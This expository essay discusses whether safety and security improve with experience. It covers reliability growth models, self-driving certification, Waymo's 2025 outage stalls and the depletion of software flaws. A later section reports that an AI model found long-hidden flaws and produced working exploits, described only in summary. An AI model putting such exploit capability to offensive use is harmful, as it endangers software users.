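Software reliability growth models drop the premise that the system stays the same. They assume that developers repair the faults they find, and they extrapolate the resulting improvement. One of the first was the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), it assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same constant rate c, and that every repair is instant and adds no new faults. The expected failure rate after time t is then

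λ(t) = N·c·e^(−ct).

With 50 faults, each causing failure at a rate of 1% a day, the program initially fails every other day. After 300 days it fails about once in 40 days. It can fail at most 50 times, so the total hazard stays finite.

Other growth models are less optimistic. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures by time t is α·ln(βt + 1), where α and β are constants that engineers estimate from the data. The failure rate keeps falling, but the expected total grows without limit. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) associates this type of model with the assumption that repairs can introduce new faults. It also warns that growth models may not give reasonable predictions if the failure data show no improvement.

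A proven-in-use argument assumes that the system and its environment stay constant, while a growth model assumes that the environment stays constant and the system improves. Both fail if the environment becomes harsher, though neither needs it to become calmer. If new users trigger each remaining fault three times as often, the failure rate triples immediately, and a curve fitted to the old users' failures would not predict the increase. The system can also stop improving. In a version of the Jelinski–Moranda model where each monthly update adds one new fault, the failure rate levels off at one failure a month, because faults then surface as fast as developers add them.

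Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that testing brings diminishing returns even when conditions are stable. After 40 failures in their data from a command and control system, the time spent on testing was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures surface early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They estimated that meeting an aviation-style target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

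Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues advise against judging a self-driving car's safety from a falling number of "disengagements", the occasions on which a human driver takes over. Growth models predicted this number well for Waymo, so they are useful for planning tests. But a downward trend doesn't mean that every update was an improvement. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the model's prediction would stay the same until the next failure. The number may also fall because drivers come to trust the car and take over less often when they should.

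### Extending a record step by step

The regulations for commercial aircraft say that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That lifetime may include 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation of how certification can work all the same. Let f be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and p its chance of failing on any one flight if it does have one. The probability that it survives n flights is

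f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't depend on n. If careful development justifies f = 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never causes a catastrophe, however many flights there are. Certifiers also want some protection in case the software is faulty, and the record helps provide it. Rushby and colleagues found that, for f above 0.9, the survival probability stays well above f even in the worst case if the record contains at least a tenth of the flights in question.

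By that standard, 1,000 test flights cover about 10,000 flights, far short of a lifetime. But at first the authority only needs enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong, those flights join the record and support another six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". They offer it as an account of existing practice and suggest asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

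Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much further operation each step can support. With 92% prior confidence that a vehicle's self-driving functions have no dangerous fault, a failure-free record supports 95% confidence that there will be no accident during five times as much further operation. A growing fleet completes that operation in less calendar time. When vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation increases with the square of time, so reaching six times the original total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. A year without failures therefore supports 95% confidence for roughly the next 17 months.

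The calculation uses the same failure probability for the past and the future. Suppose every trip in the next period is twice as risky for a faulty vehicle. In the worst case, the chance of an accident over the same amount of operation rises from about 5% to 6%. If every trip is ten times as risky, the chance rises to 7%. It can't exceed 8%, because there is a 92% chance that the vehicle has no fault.

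A change in conditions weakens the prediction more if it creates new ways to fail. "No dangerous fault" means no fault that the expected conditions can trigger, and Ariane 5's guidance software had met that standard on Ariane 4. If there is a 10% chance that the next period will expose a fault that the earlier conditions couldn't trigger, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 86%. It cannot exceed 90%, however long the old record is, because that record contains no information about the new conditions.

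Each extension therefore depends on the next period being no worse than the record, or at least not worse in this way. Bishop and colleagues state this premise openly and warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. They also suggest that the roads may gradually become "more benign" as self-driving cars spread. A safety argument that relied on this suggestion would be assuming that conditions grow calmer. In their view, an operator who can show that a change doesn't reduce safety may keep using the old record. This doesn't cover an operator who is only fairly sure that the change doesn't reduce safety.

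### Putting a number on "no worse"

Conservative Bayesian inference can handle such partial confidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. In an example from Strigini (2025), engineers have "proved" that a system fails once in ten million missions. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the true rate is one in a hundred, the overall chance of failure per mission is about one in a thousand.

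In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) applied this method to claims based on partial expert knowledge in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Zhao and colleagues later applied it to the problem for which the rule of three gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

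In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, used the method to carry a record from one environment to another. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and now faces spring and summer there. Let X_A be its chance of failing in a randomly chosen winter traffic scenario, and X_B the same for summer. Nobody knows either number, so the assessor states three beliefs:

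- Pr(X_A ≤ ε) = θ: with confidence θ, the winter failure rate is no higher than a small value ε.
- Pr(X_B ≤ ε) = θ: the same holds for summer.
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ: with confidence φ, summer is no worse than winter.

The car has then got through n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure. The guaranteed confidence that its summer failure rate is at most p is the smallest value, over all priors that fit the three beliefs, of

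E[(1 − X_A)^n_A · (1 − X_B)^n_B, counting only cases with X_B ≤ p] / E[(1 − X_A)^n_A · (1 − X_B)^n_B].

Here E is the average over the prior. The formula weights each possible pair of failure rates by how likely that pair makes the two failure-free records, and the fraction is the share of the total weight on pairs with an acceptable summer rate.

In the paper's example, ε is one in 10,000, the target p is one in 1,000 and θ is 0.8. φ is 0.9 because adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in dense traffic, make up 14% of winter driving but 9% of summer driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. The winter record saves the company about 120 summer tests, so one summer scenario provides roughly as much evidence as eight winter ones.

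Confidence levels off after that, and a similar example from Zhao and colleagues shows why more old evidence stops helping. A car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatal accident, and the assessor is 99% confident that city B is no worse. The least favourable prior gives an 89% chance that the car meets its design goal in both cities, a 10% chance that it is slightly too dangerous in both, and a 1% chance that it is nearly perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. More driving in A makes the 10% case less likely but can't rule out the 1% case. The car needs to drive about 19 million miles in B to make up for that 1% of doubt. With 20% doubt it needs 170 million, which is more than it would have needed if it had started in B with the prior confidence it originally had in A.

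An extremely long failure-free record in A can increase the testing that B requires. The record is best explained by the car being nearly perfect in A, and in the worst case, a car that is nearly perfect in A is one that performs worse in B. Zhao and colleagues call this situation "too good to be true".

### From summer to winter

In the example from August 2026, the car moves from winter to summer, so the premise is that conditions become easier. If it moved from summer to winter instead, adverse scenarios would rise from 9% to 14% of driving. The same evidence would then count against the premise, and an assessor might put φ, the confidence that the new season is no worse, at 0.2 or lower.

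Zhao and colleagues proved that if φ is at most 1 − θ, an assessor whose only other belief concerns the old environment has a guaranteed confidence of zero, no matter how long the records are. With θ = 0.8, there is a 20% chance that the car misses its goal even in summer. The 20% chance that winter is no worse than summer might coincide with exactly those cases, so the assessor's beliefs don't guarantee any chance that the car is safe in winter. The company could still set the summer record aside and test the car in winter.

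The summer record may still be useful under a different premise. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, express a system's overall failure probability as a sum in which each term is the probability of one type of situation times the probability that the system fails in it. Suppose there are only two types, adverse and ordinary, and the car handles each equally well in both seasons. Its winter failure rate can then be at most 14/9, or about 1.56, times its summer rate. After 3,000 failure-free summer scenarios, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1% for summer and therefore about 0.16% for winter. This argument does not assume that winter is no worse than summer, but it fails if winter brings snow and the summer record contains none.

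The conservative method's main advantage is that it states "no worse" as a premise and attaches a number to it, φ. A reviewer can lower φ and see how much confidence remains, whereas a proven-in-use argument may leave the same premise unstated. Salako and colleagues think it too harsh to discard a record after any small change, as IEC 61508 does, and a stated φ lets an assessor give the record partial credit. Choosing φ still requires judgement, because the shares of 14% and 9% are evidence for a high value but no formula converts them into 0.9 rather than 0.8 or 0.95.

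The doubt also adds up each time a company reuses its record. A fleet that extends its operation every six months takes ten such steps in five years. If φ = 0.99 for each step, there is at least a 90% chance that none of them made conditions worse. If φ = 0.9, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and if the steps were independent, the chance would be only 35%.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

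Salako and colleagues describe how testers can justify a high φ without expecting the world to improve, by deliberately making the old environment harsher than the new one. If testers present the situations that cause the most failures more often than they will occur in real use, and keep each type of situation realistic, the failure rate in service should be no higher than in the test. Some doubt remains, because the testers may have misjudged which situations cause the most failures.

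## Whether unfamiliar situations run out

Testers can make a test harsher than real use only in ways they have thought of. For everything else, developers often rely on the assumption that the longer a system runs, the fewer unfamiliar situations remain.

### The picture behind ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a camera works perfectly but the software mistakes a pale truck for the sky. ISO (2022) calls this subject the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing reveals unknown hazardous scenarios, and engineers then change the car, or restrict where it drives, until those scenarios are no longer hazardous. The standard also covers activities after launch, so engineers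 can continue this process using experience on the road.

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. If a company can show this at launch, it only has to assume that conditions won't get worse. If the likelihood is still too high at launch and the company expects field experience to bring it down, its safety case depends on unfamiliar situations running out.

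Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry standards focuses on specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from vehicles with human supervision. A human driver can improvise when something happens that no engineer imagined.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

During his wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 driving situations and sorted them into kinds, and 50 of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

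The last situation in the log shows why. It was new when it arrived only if it is one of the 50 whose kind appears nowhere else in the log. If the log's order is random, each of the 10,000 situations was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 50 in 10,000. The chance is almost the same for the next situation, because the log before it is only one entry longer.

The algebra gives the same result. If kind i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n observations and then turns up in the next one with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that observation n + 1 is of a new kind is therefore

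Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

and the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n + 1 observations is n + 1 times this sum.

The company doesn't need to know what the unseen kinds of situation are or how many exist, but the environment must be stationary for the order of the log to be random. If it is, the 50 one-off situations should be spread evenly over the log, with about five among the last 1,000 entries. If all 50 are in those last 1,000, perhaps because the fleet has just moved to another city, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is now closer to 5%.

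The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Engineers who sort situations into narrower kinds will find more new ones, many of them harmless.

### The heavy-tail objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that carmakers can't reach safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. Koopman (2018) compares two cases, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 possible surprises, each arising once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each of them about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 possible surprises, each arising once in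 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A distribution like the second has a heavy tail, which means very rare situations together make up a large share of the total. The car would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half of the 100,000 surprises. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, that distance would take about 330 years.

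Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises, so a simple count can't distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can. In the first test, almost no surprise occurs only once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 do, so the next surprise has a 99% chance of being a new one. So a developer can tell from its own log how much the fixes are likely to help, as long as conditions stay the same.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and the next slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Engineers can also fix more than the exact situation they saw. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends using road data to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situations, but the classes have to be broad to help much. If each of the 1,000 fixes in the second case also prevented nine surprises that hadn't come up, the car would still drive only 1.11 million miles between surprises.

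### New situations per mile and per day

Unfamiliar situations can also keep getting rarer without ever running out. Suppose that after n observations, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is n^(−0.5). (Apart from a constant factor, this happens if the rth most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/r².) When the record is a hundred times as long, that chance is a tenth of what it was. But if the fleet has also grown a hundredfold, it meets ten times as many new situations per day.

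| | Observations so far | Chance that the next is new | Observations per day | New situations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fleet | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Same fleet, longer record | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Fleet 100 times larger, longer record | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

If the chance that a situation is new falls as n^(−a), where n is the number of situations on record, and both the record and the fleet grow by a factor of k, the number of new situations per day changes by a factor of k^(1−a). That number falls only if a is greater than one, which is also when the total number of kinds of situation is finite.

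A passenger cares about the risk per trip, which falls in every row of the table after the first, but a city's fire department has to deal with all of the fleet's incidents each day. Anyone who argues in a safety case that novelty will decline should therefore state whether they mean novelty per trip or the fleet's daily total.

The table still assumes that the larger fleet drives in the same environment as the smaller one, but companies usually enter new places as they add cars. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars kept encountering situations they had no script for as the company expanded to 15 American cities.

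### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first waits for a remote human assistant to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in these requests for confirmation. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stayed where they were. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride across the city.

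Waymo (2026) later gave state regulators a timeline. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

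San Francisco's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city reports that its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Waymo had handled dark traffic lights and power cuts before, and it says its procedure had worked in smaller outages. This outage was unusual because so many lights were out for so long that hundreds of cars needed help during the same hours. A log sorted by type of intersection would have contained thousands of familiar entries and given no warning.

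A made-up example shows how such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every 100 minutes on average, at unrelated times. The assistants receive about 10 requests a minute, and more than 30 in the same minute only about once in 24 years, so a team that can answer 30 a minute has ample capacity in normal conditions. Then an outage makes each moving car send requests four times as often. The team can't keep up with 40 requests a minute, and the queue grows until about 250 cars are stopped, each waiting more than eight minutes for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to tell city supervisors the ratio of assistants to cars.

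The proofs by Cohen and Hutter and by Plaut and colleagues don't cover this problem, because they assume that the mentor an agent asks for help always answers at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo similarly explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and was still adapting them to its current size. The precaution worked for a single car but contributed to gridlock when hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once.

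Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can step in sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at a dark light. This removes most of the queue, but also a human check.

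These changes should help in the next blackout. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The city has asked for emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet. Later disruptions did not involve dark signals. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the holiday, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that the company paused its service in the city again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

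### Robotaxi crash records

Despite these incidents, Waymo's crash record is good and has stayed good as the fleet has grown. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for humans).

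Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. For the human crash rate, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, covering only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

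Waymo had earlier reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, and Waymo (2026) gave 94% for the period through March. This trend rests on few events, since the latest figure reflects about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82% in all three reports. These totals change slowly because they cover the whole period since driverless service began, but if the injury rate had doubled between April and June, the reduction would have dropped to about 79%. In 2022, Liu and Feng, in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, called human-level safety a challenge and the long tail of rare events a critical bottleneck. Waymo has passed human-level safety, at least for injury crashes in these cities.

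Independent researchers largely agree. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, adds that the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, and that Austin was an exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study period and that they often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt.

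A car can get through a situation it has never met, often by slowing down or stopping, so low crash rates don't show that unfamiliar situations are running out. A safety case therefore doesn't need novelty to disappear, but the company has to show that stopping stays safe when many cars do it at once. Crash statistics leave out stalls, so they can't show this. Waymo's cities have had no appreciable snow, so its record contains little evidence about winter driving elsewhere. Even if there had been no fatal accidents, 271 million miles would be slightly less than the rule of three requires for fatal accidents alone.

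## Whether attackers run out of software flaws

A program is a finite text, so it can contain only so many mistakes, whereas nobody can list every situation a robotaxi might meet. Some of those mistakes are security flaws, which let an outsider break in, steal data or crash the machine. The depletion argument is that each fix leaves fewer flaws, so attackers have to search longer for the next one.

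A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose a program has V undiscovered flaws. Each year defenders find them at a rate of d per flaw and attackers at a rate of a per flaw, while new code adds b flaws. If the developers fix every flaw soon after either side finds it, the stock changes at the rate

V′ = b − (a + d)V,

and attackers find aV flaws a year. Take V = 200, d = 0.4 and a = 0.1. If the developers add no new code, the stock halves about every 17 months. At first, attackers find a new flaw every 18 days on average. After 4.6 years only 20 flaws are left, and the average wait is six months.

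Several things can prevent this decline. If new code adds 100 flaws a year, the stock stays at 200. If users don't install the fixes, attackers can keep using old flaws against them. And if the attackers' search power, a, rises tenfold overnight, they find 200 flaws a year instead of 20, even though the program is no worse. The depletion argument therefore assumes that attackers don't become much better at searching, which people who make the argument seldom mention. This isn't quite an assumption of calm, because the argument doesn't require attackers to lose interest.

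### What the early studies found

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) searched a public database of flaws for signs that the supply was running out, and mostly found none. For three of the four operating systems studied, the data were compatible with people finding flaws at a constant rate. Reports declined for the fourth, Red Hat 6.2, but depletion was not the only possible explanation. If hunting for flaws doesn't deplete them, publishing each discovery may help attackers more than it helps users.

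Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, objected that this database did not reliably show when a flaw had entered the code. They worked through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Over seven and a half years from May 1998, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so OpenBSD was becoming more secure, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took more than 2.6 years to surface. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used a smaller data set and predicted that flaws would run out faster.

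Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability growth models to the data, and only the Musa–Okumoto model passed their checks. Under that model, the estimated average time to find another old flaw had grown from about 20 days to about 42. They also used the model to estimate that searchers had found 68% of the old flaws, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a model whose expected total never levels off.

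A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter warn that their data don't show how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

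Later work mostly supported the OpenBSD result. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that new software often has a "honeymoon" before anyone discloses its first flaw. Reliability growth models predict the opposite, that failures come fastest right after release. The study used up to a decade of data on popular operating systems, servers and applications, and followed each version from its release to its fourth disclosed flaw. The length of the honeymoon depended mainly on how familiar people were with the system, and much less on the quality of the code. Reusing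 old code shortened the honeymoon, since attackers already knew that code.

In the model, *a* starts low and rises as attackers learn, much as the Therac-25's operators became faster with practice. If a company cites a quiet first year as evidence of security, the quiet may only reflect the honeymoon period, before attackers have become familiar with the software.

### A jump in search power

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

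The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The feature containing it dates from 1998, so the flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it for another two decades. Anthropic found it in a batch of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers have tested with millions of random files.

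Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. These were not complete attacks on a real user's browser, because the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other layers of defence, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws. The difference is still meaningful because both models faced the same simplified target.

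In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues graded crashes on a five-level severity scale. Two earlier models each reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to do this, and the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A company that estimates how well future attackers will be able to search for flaws therefore has to consider progress in AI as a whole.

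These results also change what the older estimates mean. When Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 68% of OpenBSD's old flaws, they extrapolated from what searchers could find at the time. The supply of flaws is finite, as the depletion argument assumes, but nobody can count the flaws that today's methods miss.

More recently, Techzine reports, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. New code from two releases is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the search with Opus 4.6 had left many flaws for a better model to find.

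### The forecast of a new equilibrium

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to help defenders more than attackers once security reaches a "new equilibrium". They warn that the transition may be "tumultuous" and that attackers could have the short-term advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

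The model from the start of this section shows what such a forecast requires. Suppose the program holds steady at 200 flaws, with 100 new ones added each year, and then better tools arrive.

| Change | Attackers' finds per year when they get the tools | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No new tools | 20 | 20 |
| Only attackers search ten times as fast | 200 | 71 |
| Both sides search ten times as fast | 200 | 20 |
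| Both do, but defenders start six months earlier | 47 | 20 |
| Both do at once, and developers catch 90% of new flaws before release | 200 | 2 |

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, attacks surge and then return to their old level. In this example, the excess halves about every seven weeks. A head start for defenders makes the surge smaller but doesn't change the long-run level. Defenders end up better off only if their search power grows more than the attackers' does, or if they put fewer flaws into new software.

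Carlini and colleagues give historical and practical reasons to expect this. Their precedent is fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that the tools would help attackers find flaws, which they did. Today fuzzing is a standard part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses it to test important open-source software. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a skilled person has to work out which of a fuzzer's crashes are useful for an attack, while Mythos Preview can do much of that work itself.

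A stronger reason is that developers can search their code before they release it, when attackers usually can't see it. The last row of the table shows how much this could achieve. Searching before release would not remove flaws from software already in use, but that older code would matter less over the years.

Developers could also use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders don't have to find them one by one. Writing such proofs has traditionally taken experts a lot of time, and AI could make it faster. But a proof covers only the properties and the parts of the code that somebody has specified. Mythos Preview found a similar gap in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. The developers had written it in a language that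 normally prevents memory errors, but the flaw was in an operation that the language's protections don't cover.

The forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, and its supporters could attribute every bad year to the transition. But several observations would count against it. If software that developers had searched thoroughly before release turned out to have as many serious flaws as older software, the main reason for optimism would be gone. It would also be a bad sign if each new AI model kept finding many serious flaws in code that the previous model had already searched, as happened with Firefox. And if attackers were still exploiting more flaws every year after defenders had used these tools widely for several years, the transition would no longer be a good explanation.

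Measuring how many flaws independent searches have in common would test more directly whether flaws are running out. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate comes out too low.

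### Flaws and attacks in 2026

The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and attributes most of the discoveries to AI-assisted searches (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a second count of 97,664 flaws, compared with 48,150 for 2025.

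A flaw enters these counts when somebody reports it, which may be decades after a programmer wrote it, so the increase doesn't show that software has become worse. The model predicts such an increase when search power jumps, whether or not the stock of flaws is close to running out.

VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, this implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with about 670 in 2025. Google's analysts count far fewer but also see an increase. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At a yearly rate, that is an increase of about two thirds.

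Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Defenders could fix thousands of other flaws without hindering attackers much, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of how much harder attacks have become.

The premise that users install fixes looks especially weak. The security firm Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026 attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

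Google's analysts attribute the rise in attacks mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that are already public, not to a surge in unknown ones. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can, on its own, turn public information about a fixed flaw into a working exploit, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In the model, a fix removes a flaw immediately, but publishing a fix may at first increase the danger for a user who waits 87 days to install it.

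Attackers may not have made full use of AI yet. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI used in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, although investigators can't always tell which tools an attacker used. If the true share is that low, the worst of the transition could still be ahead.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's public ledger gives unusually detailed figures on whether fixes keep up with discovery. It lists 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12% of those reported.

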